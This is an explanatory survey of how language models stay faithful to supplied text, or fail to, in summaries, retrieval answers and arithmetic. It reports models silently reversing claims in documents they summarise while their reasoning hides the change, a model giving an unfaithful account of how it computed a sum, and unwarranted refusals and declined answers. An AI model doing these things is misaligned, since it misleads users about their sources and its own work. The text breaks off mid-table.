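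Even when the original answer was correct, the unfaithful steps could lead to unfaithful answers on other questions. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions about the mistaken steps in these cases, and the DeepSeek model answered unfaithfully 59.5% of the time. That rate is inflated because the researchers generated five questions per case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

Training that rewarded correct final answers without penalising faulty reasoning steps made the problem worse. The DeepSeek model's answers became more faithful during this training, but its reasoning chains became less faithful.

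Nie and colleagues address this with FaithRL, in which a separate model checks each sentence in the chain against the passage. If the final answer is wrong, the whole chain receives a reward of −1. If the answer is right, each faithful sentence receives +1 and each unfaithful one −1, with deductions for repetition. Without those deductions, a model could collect rewards by writing true sentences that add nothing.

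The method also cuts a reasoning chain at its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the faithful part. Comparing two continuations with the same beginning during training helps to penalise the mistake without penalising the steps before it.

Across five sets of questions, FaithRL raised the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, compared with 77.3% for training on final answers alone. The gain was larger in the reasoning. On the news questions, the share of unfaithful sentences in chains with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Removing the cut-and-continue step lowered the average share of faithful answers to 67.2%, so most of the improvement in answers depended on that step.

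For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of faithful answers rose only from 90.1% to 91.5%. Training on final answers alone lowered it to 81.8%. The researchers trained models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the benefit for much larger models is unknown.

### Amplifying the document's effect

Training is expensive, and a simpler approach is to change the next-token scores while the model writes. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, does with a document what classifier-free guidance does with a system prompt: it exaggerates the difference that the text makes. If $s_{\text{with}}(w)$ and $s_{\text{without}}(w)$ are the two scores for a token *w*, the new score is

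$$s'(w)=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}(w)-\alpha\,s_{\text{without}}(w),$$

where α sets the strength of the effect. At α = 0 nothing changes.

Suppose a document says that Google developed the iPhone. With the document, the model gives "Apple" a score of 5 and "Google" a score of 4. Without it, the scores are 6 and 1. If these are the only two candidates, the model ordinarily chooses "Google" with a probability of 27%. At α = 1, the new scores are

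$$\text{Apple: }2\times5-6=4,\qquad \text{Google: }2\times4-1=7,$$

and the probability of "Google" rises to 95%. The document had already made "Google" much more likely than it would otherwise have been, and the method amplifies that change until it outweighs the model's preference for "Apple".

The same calculation can do harm when there is no conflict. Suppose another document correctly says that Apple developed the iPhone but also mentions Google as a competitor. The scores for "Apple" and "Google" might be 6 and 3 with the document, and 6 and 0 without it. The model would normally choose "Apple" with a probability of 95%, but at α = 1 both tokens score 6 and become equally likely. The method amplifies every word the document makes more likely, including words the document only mentions. A variant called AdaCAD reduces this risk by adjusting α according to how much the document changes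 the model's predictions.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, propose a successor that adds a bonus to the score of every token in the source text:

$$s'(w)=\begin{cases}s(w)+\Delta(w) & \text{if } w \text{ appears in the source,}\\ s(w) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. In the first iPhone example, a bonus of 2 would raise the score for "Google" from 4 to 6 and bring its probability to 73%, if "Apple" did not appear in the document. If both names appeared, both would receive the bonus and the odds would stay the same.

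A second version varies the bonus with *D*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the document changes the next-token probabilities:

$$\Delta=\delta_{\min}+(\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min})\,D.$$

The third, token-aware version gives larger bonuses to source tokens that currently receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

The researchers tested three older models on questions where the supplied text agreed with the model's learned knowledge and on questions where it conflicted. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct according to the supplied text.

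| Model and type of text | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Token-aware boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, agreeing | 48.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, agreeing | 47.9% | 39.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, agreeing | 66.8% | 48.4% | 73.4% |
| Mistral 7B, conflicting | 50.1% | 73.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, conflicting | 44.9% | 74.2% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, conflicting | 58.5% | 86.5% | 32.4% |

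Boosting, which gives a bonus to words from the source, helped most when the text did not conflict with learned knowledge. When there was a conflict, it did worse than both older methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handling such conflicts requires a method that suppresses the learned answer, which boosting does not do.

It was more useful for summaries. With Llama 3 8B, the second version scored 66.9 on an automatic measure of factual consistency for one set of news summaries, compared with 51.9 for the best older method. Human raters gave token-aware boosting 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness and AdaCAD 4.03. But the main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much the method improves on an unmodified model.

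On one graphics processor, generating a news summary took 1.4 seconds with a fixed bonus, 2.0 seconds with the second version and 10.4 seconds with the token-aware one. All three methods need access to the model's next-token scores.

### When the document is wrong

A model should sometimes reject a document's claims. Retrieved pages can be outdated or deliberately misleading, and a model that always follows them will repeat their errors. FaithEval scores the answer that wood is magnetic as correct if the passage supports that claim, whereas *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) scores the same kind of answer as a failure.

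They wrote true and false passages for 3,629 questions about dated news events and varied the instructions. In one prompt, they told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer the models believed if the two conflicted. In another, they told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it if it was and decline otherwise.

The second prompt made models more likely to repeat the passage's false answer about events before their training cutoffs, even though it sounds safer. The rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

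This is likely because the prompt instructed the model to give the passage priority and to check mainly that it was relevant and consistent. A fluent false passage can pass both tests. On 902 questions about more recent events, giving the passage priority without a check raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding the check lowered it only to 95.6%.

Warning the model about misleading passages and telling it to prioritise its learned knowledge worked better. This prompt restored 98.9% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the checking prompt, and hardly changed accuracy when the passages were true. But this defence depends on the model having learned the answer. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still repeated 75.2% of the false answers.

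Separating reporting what a text says from endorsing it would resolve much of the dispute over whether a model should follow the text or its learned knowledge. If a document wrongly dates a battle to 2013, a model can accurately report that "the document dates the battle to 2013", whereas answering "the battle took place in 2013" endorses the error. FaithEval tests whether a model reports what the text says, but its prompt requires an exact answer with no commentary, so the model has to state the text's claim as if it were true.

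Models can switch between the supplied text and their own knowledge when the prompt makes clear which to use. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences with two instructions. When told to use only the document, the models almost always gave its answer. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Longer passages may influence answers more. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge to 33.7% with a plausible one that conflicted with it.

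If a request doesn't make clear which answer the user wants, the model can give both, noting that the document gives 2013 but the battle took place in 1620. Llama 4 Scout did something similar in another test by Kochelka and colleagues, objecting that an album could not have come out in 1848 because the singer had not yet been born. The objection broke its instructions, but it let the user see the disagreement and decide what to do. Writing 1620 without comment hid the disagreement. The same can happen when a model changes a disputed claim in a summary or an implausible number in a report without telling the user.

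## Changing what a document says when summarising it

A model's summary can claim more than its source does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a clinical trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial tested two weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the trial as showing that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

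A summary of the trial could go wrong in several ways. The overgeneralisation below is Llama's, slightly shortened, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Error | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Dulaglutide lowered patients' BMI. | The trial found no effect on BMI. |
| Unsupported addition | Dulaglutide also protected patients' kidneys. | The conclusion does not mention kidneys. |
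| Lost qualification | Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo. | The patients' age, the doses and the 26-week limit are missing. |
| Overgeneralisation | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. | One trial's result has become a general claim. |
| Reversed meaning | The placebo controlled blood sugar better than dulaglutide. | The main finding is the wrong way round. |

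These categories overlap. A reversal is a contradiction of the main point, and a lost qualification often produces an overgeneralisation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives the hypothetical example of a report that use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary that says only that use rose 12% turns a regional figure into a worldwide one, although every word comes from the report.

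### Published error rates

The AI company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain material the source doesn't support. Grok-3's rate was 2.1% on the leaderboard's original documents, according to figures collected by the claim-checking site Lenz, and 5.8% on the larger and harder set that Vectara introduced later.

Grok-3 did even worse on FaithJudge, a separate test that covers both summaries and answers based on a document. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), an AI judge is given other models' responses to the same document, with the errors that people found in them, before it scores a new response. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.3% for Grok-3 and 15.9% for GPT-4o.

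Newer models still make these errors. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists a hallucination rate of 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's harder set in May 2026. Grok-3's 2.1% comes from the easier documents, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Length is one likely reason for the higher rates on the new set, whose articles run from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. The chance of an error grows with the number of claims, as it does with the number of constraints. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about an 18% chance. A long document can also make each claim harder to get right. But Vectara changed the difficulty of its documents as well as their length, so the comparison doesn't show how much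 length alone matters.

Hallucination rates also depend on the scoring rule. Vectara calculates a model's rate only over the articles it summarises. If a model declines 10 of 100 articles and makes errors in 9 of the other 90, its rate is 10% under this rule, but 19% if refusals count as failures. A model can also lower its rate by writing shorter summaries, which give it fewer chances to err.

### Broader conclusions than the original

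To measure overgeneralisation, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. There were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones. The researchers called a conclusion *generalised* if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. They checked only whether the original text had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

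Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries of those abstracts that did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
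| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Most of the models did worse when asked to be accurate. Lowering the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0, which makes the output less random, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

For full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than the underlying shares do. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts as 39 times more likely than the originals to generalise, but in the table the share of its summaries that generalise is about four and a half times the share of originals that do.

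Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The evidence is mixed, since ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less often than GPT-4 Turbo. All ten models are also now old.

The results also depend heavily on verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' results across eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that switched from the past tense to the present. In one of their examples from a newer model, the abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and the summary changed this to "is associated". Many readers would accept that as ordinary summarising. Grawitch, responding to the study in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for.

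Small changes in wording can matter. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted unquantified statements differently, and that the models read them more broadly than a paper's authors may intend. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe dulaglutide for longer than 26 weeks also needs to know how long a period the evidence covers.

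Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may encourage overgeneralisation, because human raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers. They did not test this. A later study compared models before and after preference training, but for a more serious error, in which a summary can reverse the meaning of its source.

### When the document makes a false or offensive claim

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave GPT-4o a document reporting that a large study had confirmed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, and told it to report only what the document stated. GPT-4o replied that the study had found consistent evidence refuting the claim. The claim is false, but the summary misreports the document.

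The researchers built 940 pairs of documents to study this behaviour. The documents in each pair share a template and differ only in their central claim. The *confirming* version makes a claim that agrees with what models have generally learned, for example that infants should sleep on their backs. The *opposing* version contradicts it, for example by saying that infants should sleep on their stomachs. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. They cover health and scientific misinformation, social stereotypes, ordinary facts, mathematics and contested questions.

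Each model wrote a one-sentence summary, and an AI judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, gave it one of eight labels. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The other six labels counted as failures:

- weakening the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims"
- inserting a judgement such as "falsely"
- adding a correction after the claim
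- treating the document as fiction, satire or a hypothetical
- refusing to summarise it
- silently reversing the claim

The main measure, *FaithGap*, is the difference between the two faithfulness rates:

$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{FaithRate(confirming)}-\text{FaithRate(opposing)}.$$

After preference training, Tulu-3 70B, an open-weight model, faithfully summarised 96.7% of the confirming documents and 65.5% of the opposing ones, a gap of 31.2 percentage points. The documents in each pair are otherwise identical, so general difficulty with summarising can't explain the gap.

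All 22 model versions had a gap, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where a model is less likely to have learned one settled answer, every gap was within five points of zero.

Larger models usually had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, and it also grew with size in the final versions of the other four open-weight families. But size alone doesn't explain the gap, which was smaller for Tulu-3 70B than for Tulu-3 8B before preference training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also had smaller gaps than Llama 3.1 70B, at 20.5 and 15.8 points, which counts against the paper's claim that better models are less faithful.

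Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from hallucination, a term they reserve for invented content. A silent reversal is still a context inconsistency, because it contradicts text in the prompt. Huang and colleagues exclude open refusals on safety grounds from faithfulness hallucinations.

### The effect of preference training

Four of the models have public versions from each stage of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see where the gap grew. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

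| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

These models were trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

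Preference training also changed how Tulu-3 70B failed. On opposing documents about misinformation and stereotypes, its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Most of the new failures were silent reversals, which give the reader no sign that the model has changed anything. These rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The researchers propose that the preference data penalises summaries that repeat harmful claims, but their tests only partly support this. They scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with a reward model (a model trained to predict preferences) released by the developers of Tulu 3. It favoured the faithful response less often on misinformation and stereotypes (78.6% of pairs) than on contested questions (97.4%), but still favoured it in most pairs.

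They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety-related data. Removing that data reduced the gap on misinformation and stereotypes from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but increased it on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. The overall gap fell only slightly, from 21.8 to 20.2, so safety data seems to explain only a modest part of the problem. Much of the rest may come from learned knowledge overriding the supplied text.

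Different preference data can reduce the gap. The team repeated Tulu-3 8B's preference training with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The team did not check whether the new training made the model less safe or less capable in other ways.

### Refusals and silent reversals

FaithGap counts an open refusal and a silent reversal as equally bad, so it is a poor guide to how often a model misleads its user. The next table covers three models without a system prompt. Its last two columns give shares of the models' responses to opposing documents.

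| Model | FaithGap | Silent reversals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2 points | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 points | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.4 points | 10.7% | 0.0% |

Claude has the largest gap but the fewest silent reversals, while DeepSeek has the most silent reversals despite having the smallest gap. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to read the document or try another tool.

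Some of the other labels are also debatable. A summary fails if it reports the claim and then adds an objection in a sentence beginning "However", but passes if it puts the same objection in a separate note. Claude added corrections within the summary, the kind that fails, to about a quarter of its summaries of opposing documents on facts and mathematics. Readers of those summaries could still learn both what the document said and why it was wrong.

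One AI judge assigned all the labels. Five people labelled a sample of 100 responses, and the majority agreed with the judge on whether each one was faithful. The sample was small and came from only one model, so this doesn't show that the judge is equally reliable on the other responses.

The synthetic documents are a larger limitation, because they give false claims the authority of a major study. A model might reasonably treat such a text as fabricated, although that would justify adding a warning rather than reversing the claim. Tests of seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation produced only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. When asked for a direct summary, the models still failed to faithfully report between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly because they weakened the claims. The posts were short and informal, so reversals may be more common with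 documents that look like official reports.

### Asking for reasoning first

Asking a model to reason before it summarised widened the gap for 17 of the 22 versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It narrowed for the four Tulu-3 versions that had gone through preference training, and for the 70B model it fell from 31.2 to 26.1 points.

Claude's gap stayed at about 32 points, but only because its faithfulness rate fell for both kinds of document, from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming documents and from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing ones. When it reasoned first, Claude often described a document as fabricated or satirical, even if the claim was true.

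On the Reddit posts, by contrast, reasoning reduced failures for all seven models, from an average of 40.9% to 30.5%. The effect therefore depends on the document as well as the model. These tests used prompts to elicit reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

Someone reading the model's reasoning would not always notice that the summary had reversed a claim. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning discussed the document's structure or methods but left out the change to the claim.

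### Correcting the document openly

A silent correction hides what the document says, as it did with the misdated battle, and makes an unreliable source look reliable. Suppose a health official uses a model to check leaflets for unsafe advice. If a leaflet tells parents to put infants to sleep on their stomachs and the summary says "on their backs", the official will miss the dangerous advice.

Repeating a dangerous claim is risky, particularly if someone later copies the summary without its context. Correcting the claim in the same sentence reduces that risk: "The leaflet recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs, contrary to medical advice." If the user asks how their own child should sleep, the model should give the safe advice directly. Zahraei and colleagues likewise limit their argument to requests to report what a source says.

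The wording of the request affects whether a model can correct a document openly. Telling models to report only the document's content, without adding knowledge or judgement, raised faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude. For Gemma 3 12B it fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, because the model had often reported the claim faithfully and added a disclaimer, which the new instruction prohibited. Asking for the document's claim as stated, followed by a separate note on any errors, would allow that disclaimer, though the researchers did not test this.

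## Altered numbers, wrong arithmetic and wrong units

Models can also get numbers wrong in an answer that is otherwise faithful to the prompt. Suppose a user asks how far a car travels in 20 seconds at 90 km/h. That speed is 25 metres per second, so the car travels 500 metres. The table shows three ways a model could go wrong.

| Fault | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported number | 80 km/h is about 22.2 m/s, and 22.2 × 20 = 444 | 444 m |
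| Wrong arithmetic | 90 km/h is 25 m/s, and 25 × 20 = 450 | 450 m |
| Wrong unit | 90 × 20 = 1,800 | 1,800 m |

The misreported speed is a context inconsistency, because it differs from the 90 in the prompt. The other two faults are logical inconsistencies, because the answer doesn't follow from the step before it. Checking the calculations with a calculator would reveal only the wrong arithmetic. The equations 22.2 × 20 = 444 and 90 × 20 = 1,800 are both correct, although neither result answers the user's question.

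### How models read and copy numbers

A model receives a long number in pieces called tokens. Bie, Dick and colleagues explain in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, whereas people group from the right, as 1,234,567. The token "123" stands for 1,230,000 in this number but for 12,300 in 12345, so the model has to work out its value from the tokens that follow. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to use groups of three as well, while Gemma 3 uses a separate token for each digit.

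To copy a number, a model has to reproduce its tokens in order. Attention lets the model find its place in the original and makes the token that comes next there more likely. This is harder in a long list of similar numbers, because many places look alike. Digits also offer little protection against mistakes, since a wrong digit produces another ordinary number, whereas a wrong letter usually produces a misspelled word.

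Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured copying directly in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave 11 open-weight models lists of numbers with 20 decimal places and asked for Python code that contained every number.

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied exactly | Runs with every number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 41% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% |
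| 500 | 7.1% | 0% |

These figures mostly reflect missing numbers rather than altered digits. More than half of the outputs for the longest lists contained none of the numbers, and the best run stopped after 271 of the 500 numbers, which suggests a limit on output length. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers, about 2,800 digits, in every run. A model that isn't especially new can therefore copy exactly, but users can't assume that a long list is complete.

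A model can also miscopy its own result. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a problem about a bus that covers 480 km in 8 hours and then travels for 24 hours at the same speed. The model correctly calculated 60 × 24 = 1,440 km but gave 4,440 km as its answer. It was a diffusion model, which revises tokens it has already written instead of working strictly from left to right, so other models may be less prone to this error.

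Small models may instead copy a number unrelated to their working. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), researchers placed a wrong number just before the answer. Two small models gave that number as their answer 77% and 85% of the time when the words "actually it should be" introduced it, and 45% and 26% of the time when it stood alone.

### When an expected number replaces the stated one

A model can replace a number in its source with one that fits the surrounding text. Suppose a pupil writes 7 + 5 = 13 and a teacher asks a model to transcribe the page. If the model writes 7 + 5 = 12, it has hidden the mistake the teacher needed to see.

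*DiploMat* (2026) tests for this with handwritten arithmetic. The researchers placed the same image of a digit in two equations, one of which made a different digit more likely. All ten models that could read images wrote that digit more often when the arithmetic favoured it, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points. Dedicated handwriting recognisers showed almost no difference.

When the researchers asked for the digit and then the equation, up to 13.7% of a model's replies gave the written digit on its own but the expected one in the equation. In those cases the model had read the digit correctly and then changed it. Asking for the equation first made the model more likely to repeat the error when it then gave the digit on its own.

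Typed documents can produce a similar conflict. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions with and without a relevant document. They multiplied the numbers in many of the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document, while the original document gave 30 mg.

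| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Models generally accepted a document's number less often the further it was from their own answer. They also accepted the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

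Rejecting a dose of 300 mg protects the user, and the question was about the drug, not the document. The same tendency would be a fault if the user were checking the document for errors. An answer that matches neither the document nor the model's own answer is harder to defend. When only the document was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 90.3% of the time, its own answer 4.1% of the time, and some other answer 5.6% of the time. In one case the document gave the year as 1987, the model's own answer was 1975, and it replied 1977.

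All six models are old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. *DiploMat* suggests that the problem persists, at least when a model reads numbers from an image.

### Changing only the numbers in a problem

A model that handles numbers well should be just as accurate on a word problem when the quantities change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics questions. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers.

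The method for solving each problem stayed the same, but accuracy varied. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets of problems differed by more than 12 percentage points. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, which could mean the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

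That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, a problem the original study had not recognised. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

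Larger numbers no longer made a significant difference when the models wrote Python code to calculate the answer instead of calculating it themselves. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore probably arithmetic errors. The retest doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that adding one irrelevant statement to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using new statements because the originals were not public. Many of the new statements were ambiguous. For example, a reader could reasonably change the total in a basketball problem if told that three of the player's baskets were later ruled two-pointers. After the ambiguous statements were removed, accuracy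 fell by at most 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

The filter kept only 117 of 945 problems, and it may have removed some of the most tempting distractions along with the unfair ones. Still, the result gives little reason to think that current models fail at simple word problems just because the details have changed.

### How models add

Language models may add numbers differently from the way people learn to at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated that the total was near 92. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, and combining the two results gave 95.

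When a user asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but developed its own way of calculating during training. The answer is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful in the other sense, because it misreports how the model reached that answer. When a sum is wrong, such an explanation gives little help in finding the error.

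Other research gives a possible reason for the two paths. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, review evidence that models represent numbers partly with repeating waves. A wave with period *T* gives a number *n* the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

A wave with a period of 10 gives 36, 46 and 56 the same coordinates, so it identifies the last digit. A wave with a period of 2 distinguishes even from odd numbers. A wave with a very long period changes slowly, so it indicates a number's approximate size.

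Knowing the rough size and last digit of the answer is enough for 36 + 59, but not for a long sum, because the model must get every digit right. It usually writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Unless it works out the carries first, it has to choose the first digit of the answer before adding the last digits, which can change it. For example, 4,995 + 5,004 = 9,999, but 4,995 + 5,005 = 10,000.

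Bie and colleagues asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and found two common errors. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways. It might treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456, which gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these errors accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

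Errors on close carries often behaved as if they were independent, so each additional close carry lowers the chance of a correct sum, much as each added constraint lowers the chance of a flawless answer. About one column in five produces a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If the model got 2% of close carries wrong, it would handle all 15 correctly in 74% of such sums, compared with 96% for a 10-digit sum with two close carries.

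Misalignment seems to be related to how models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. But Bie and colleagues found more misalignments overall in the models with single-digit tokens, so splitting every number into separate digits is not an easy fix.

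### Why long multiplication is harder

In an addition, each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits and a carry of 0 or 1. In a multiplication, it can depend on many pairs. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out the calculation. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, digit *k* of the product is

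$$c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. "Mod 10" means keeping only the last digit.

When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers, the last digit of the answer depends on one product, but the fourth digit from the right depends on four products and a carry that combines six more. The carries are also larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column is 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8, or 170, so the model has to carry 17.

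Bai and colleagues trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer directly. After ordinary training, it got less than 1% of the problems right, and a larger network did no better. The small network learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on examples with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed those steps. This network reached 100% accuracy. A small network can therefore do the calculation, but ordinary training did not teach it a method that worked.

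*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that much of the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the partial products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby digits, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The two papers are compatible, because multiplication is hard for a network that has to gather scattered digits at once and much easier if it can store intermediate results.

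When language models multiply incorrectly, their answers often look reasonable. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. A user checking with a rough estimate would miss most errors of that size.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still odd or even as it should have been 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. This fits the idea that the model represents whether a number is even separately from its exact value. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in similar-sized Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't describe language models in general.

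### Long sums in current models

The strongest current models rarely make arithmetic mistakes when they have room to reason. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models 220 problems in October 2026, 20 at each length, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and no calculator. The table shows how many answers to the longest problems were exactly right.

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
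|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
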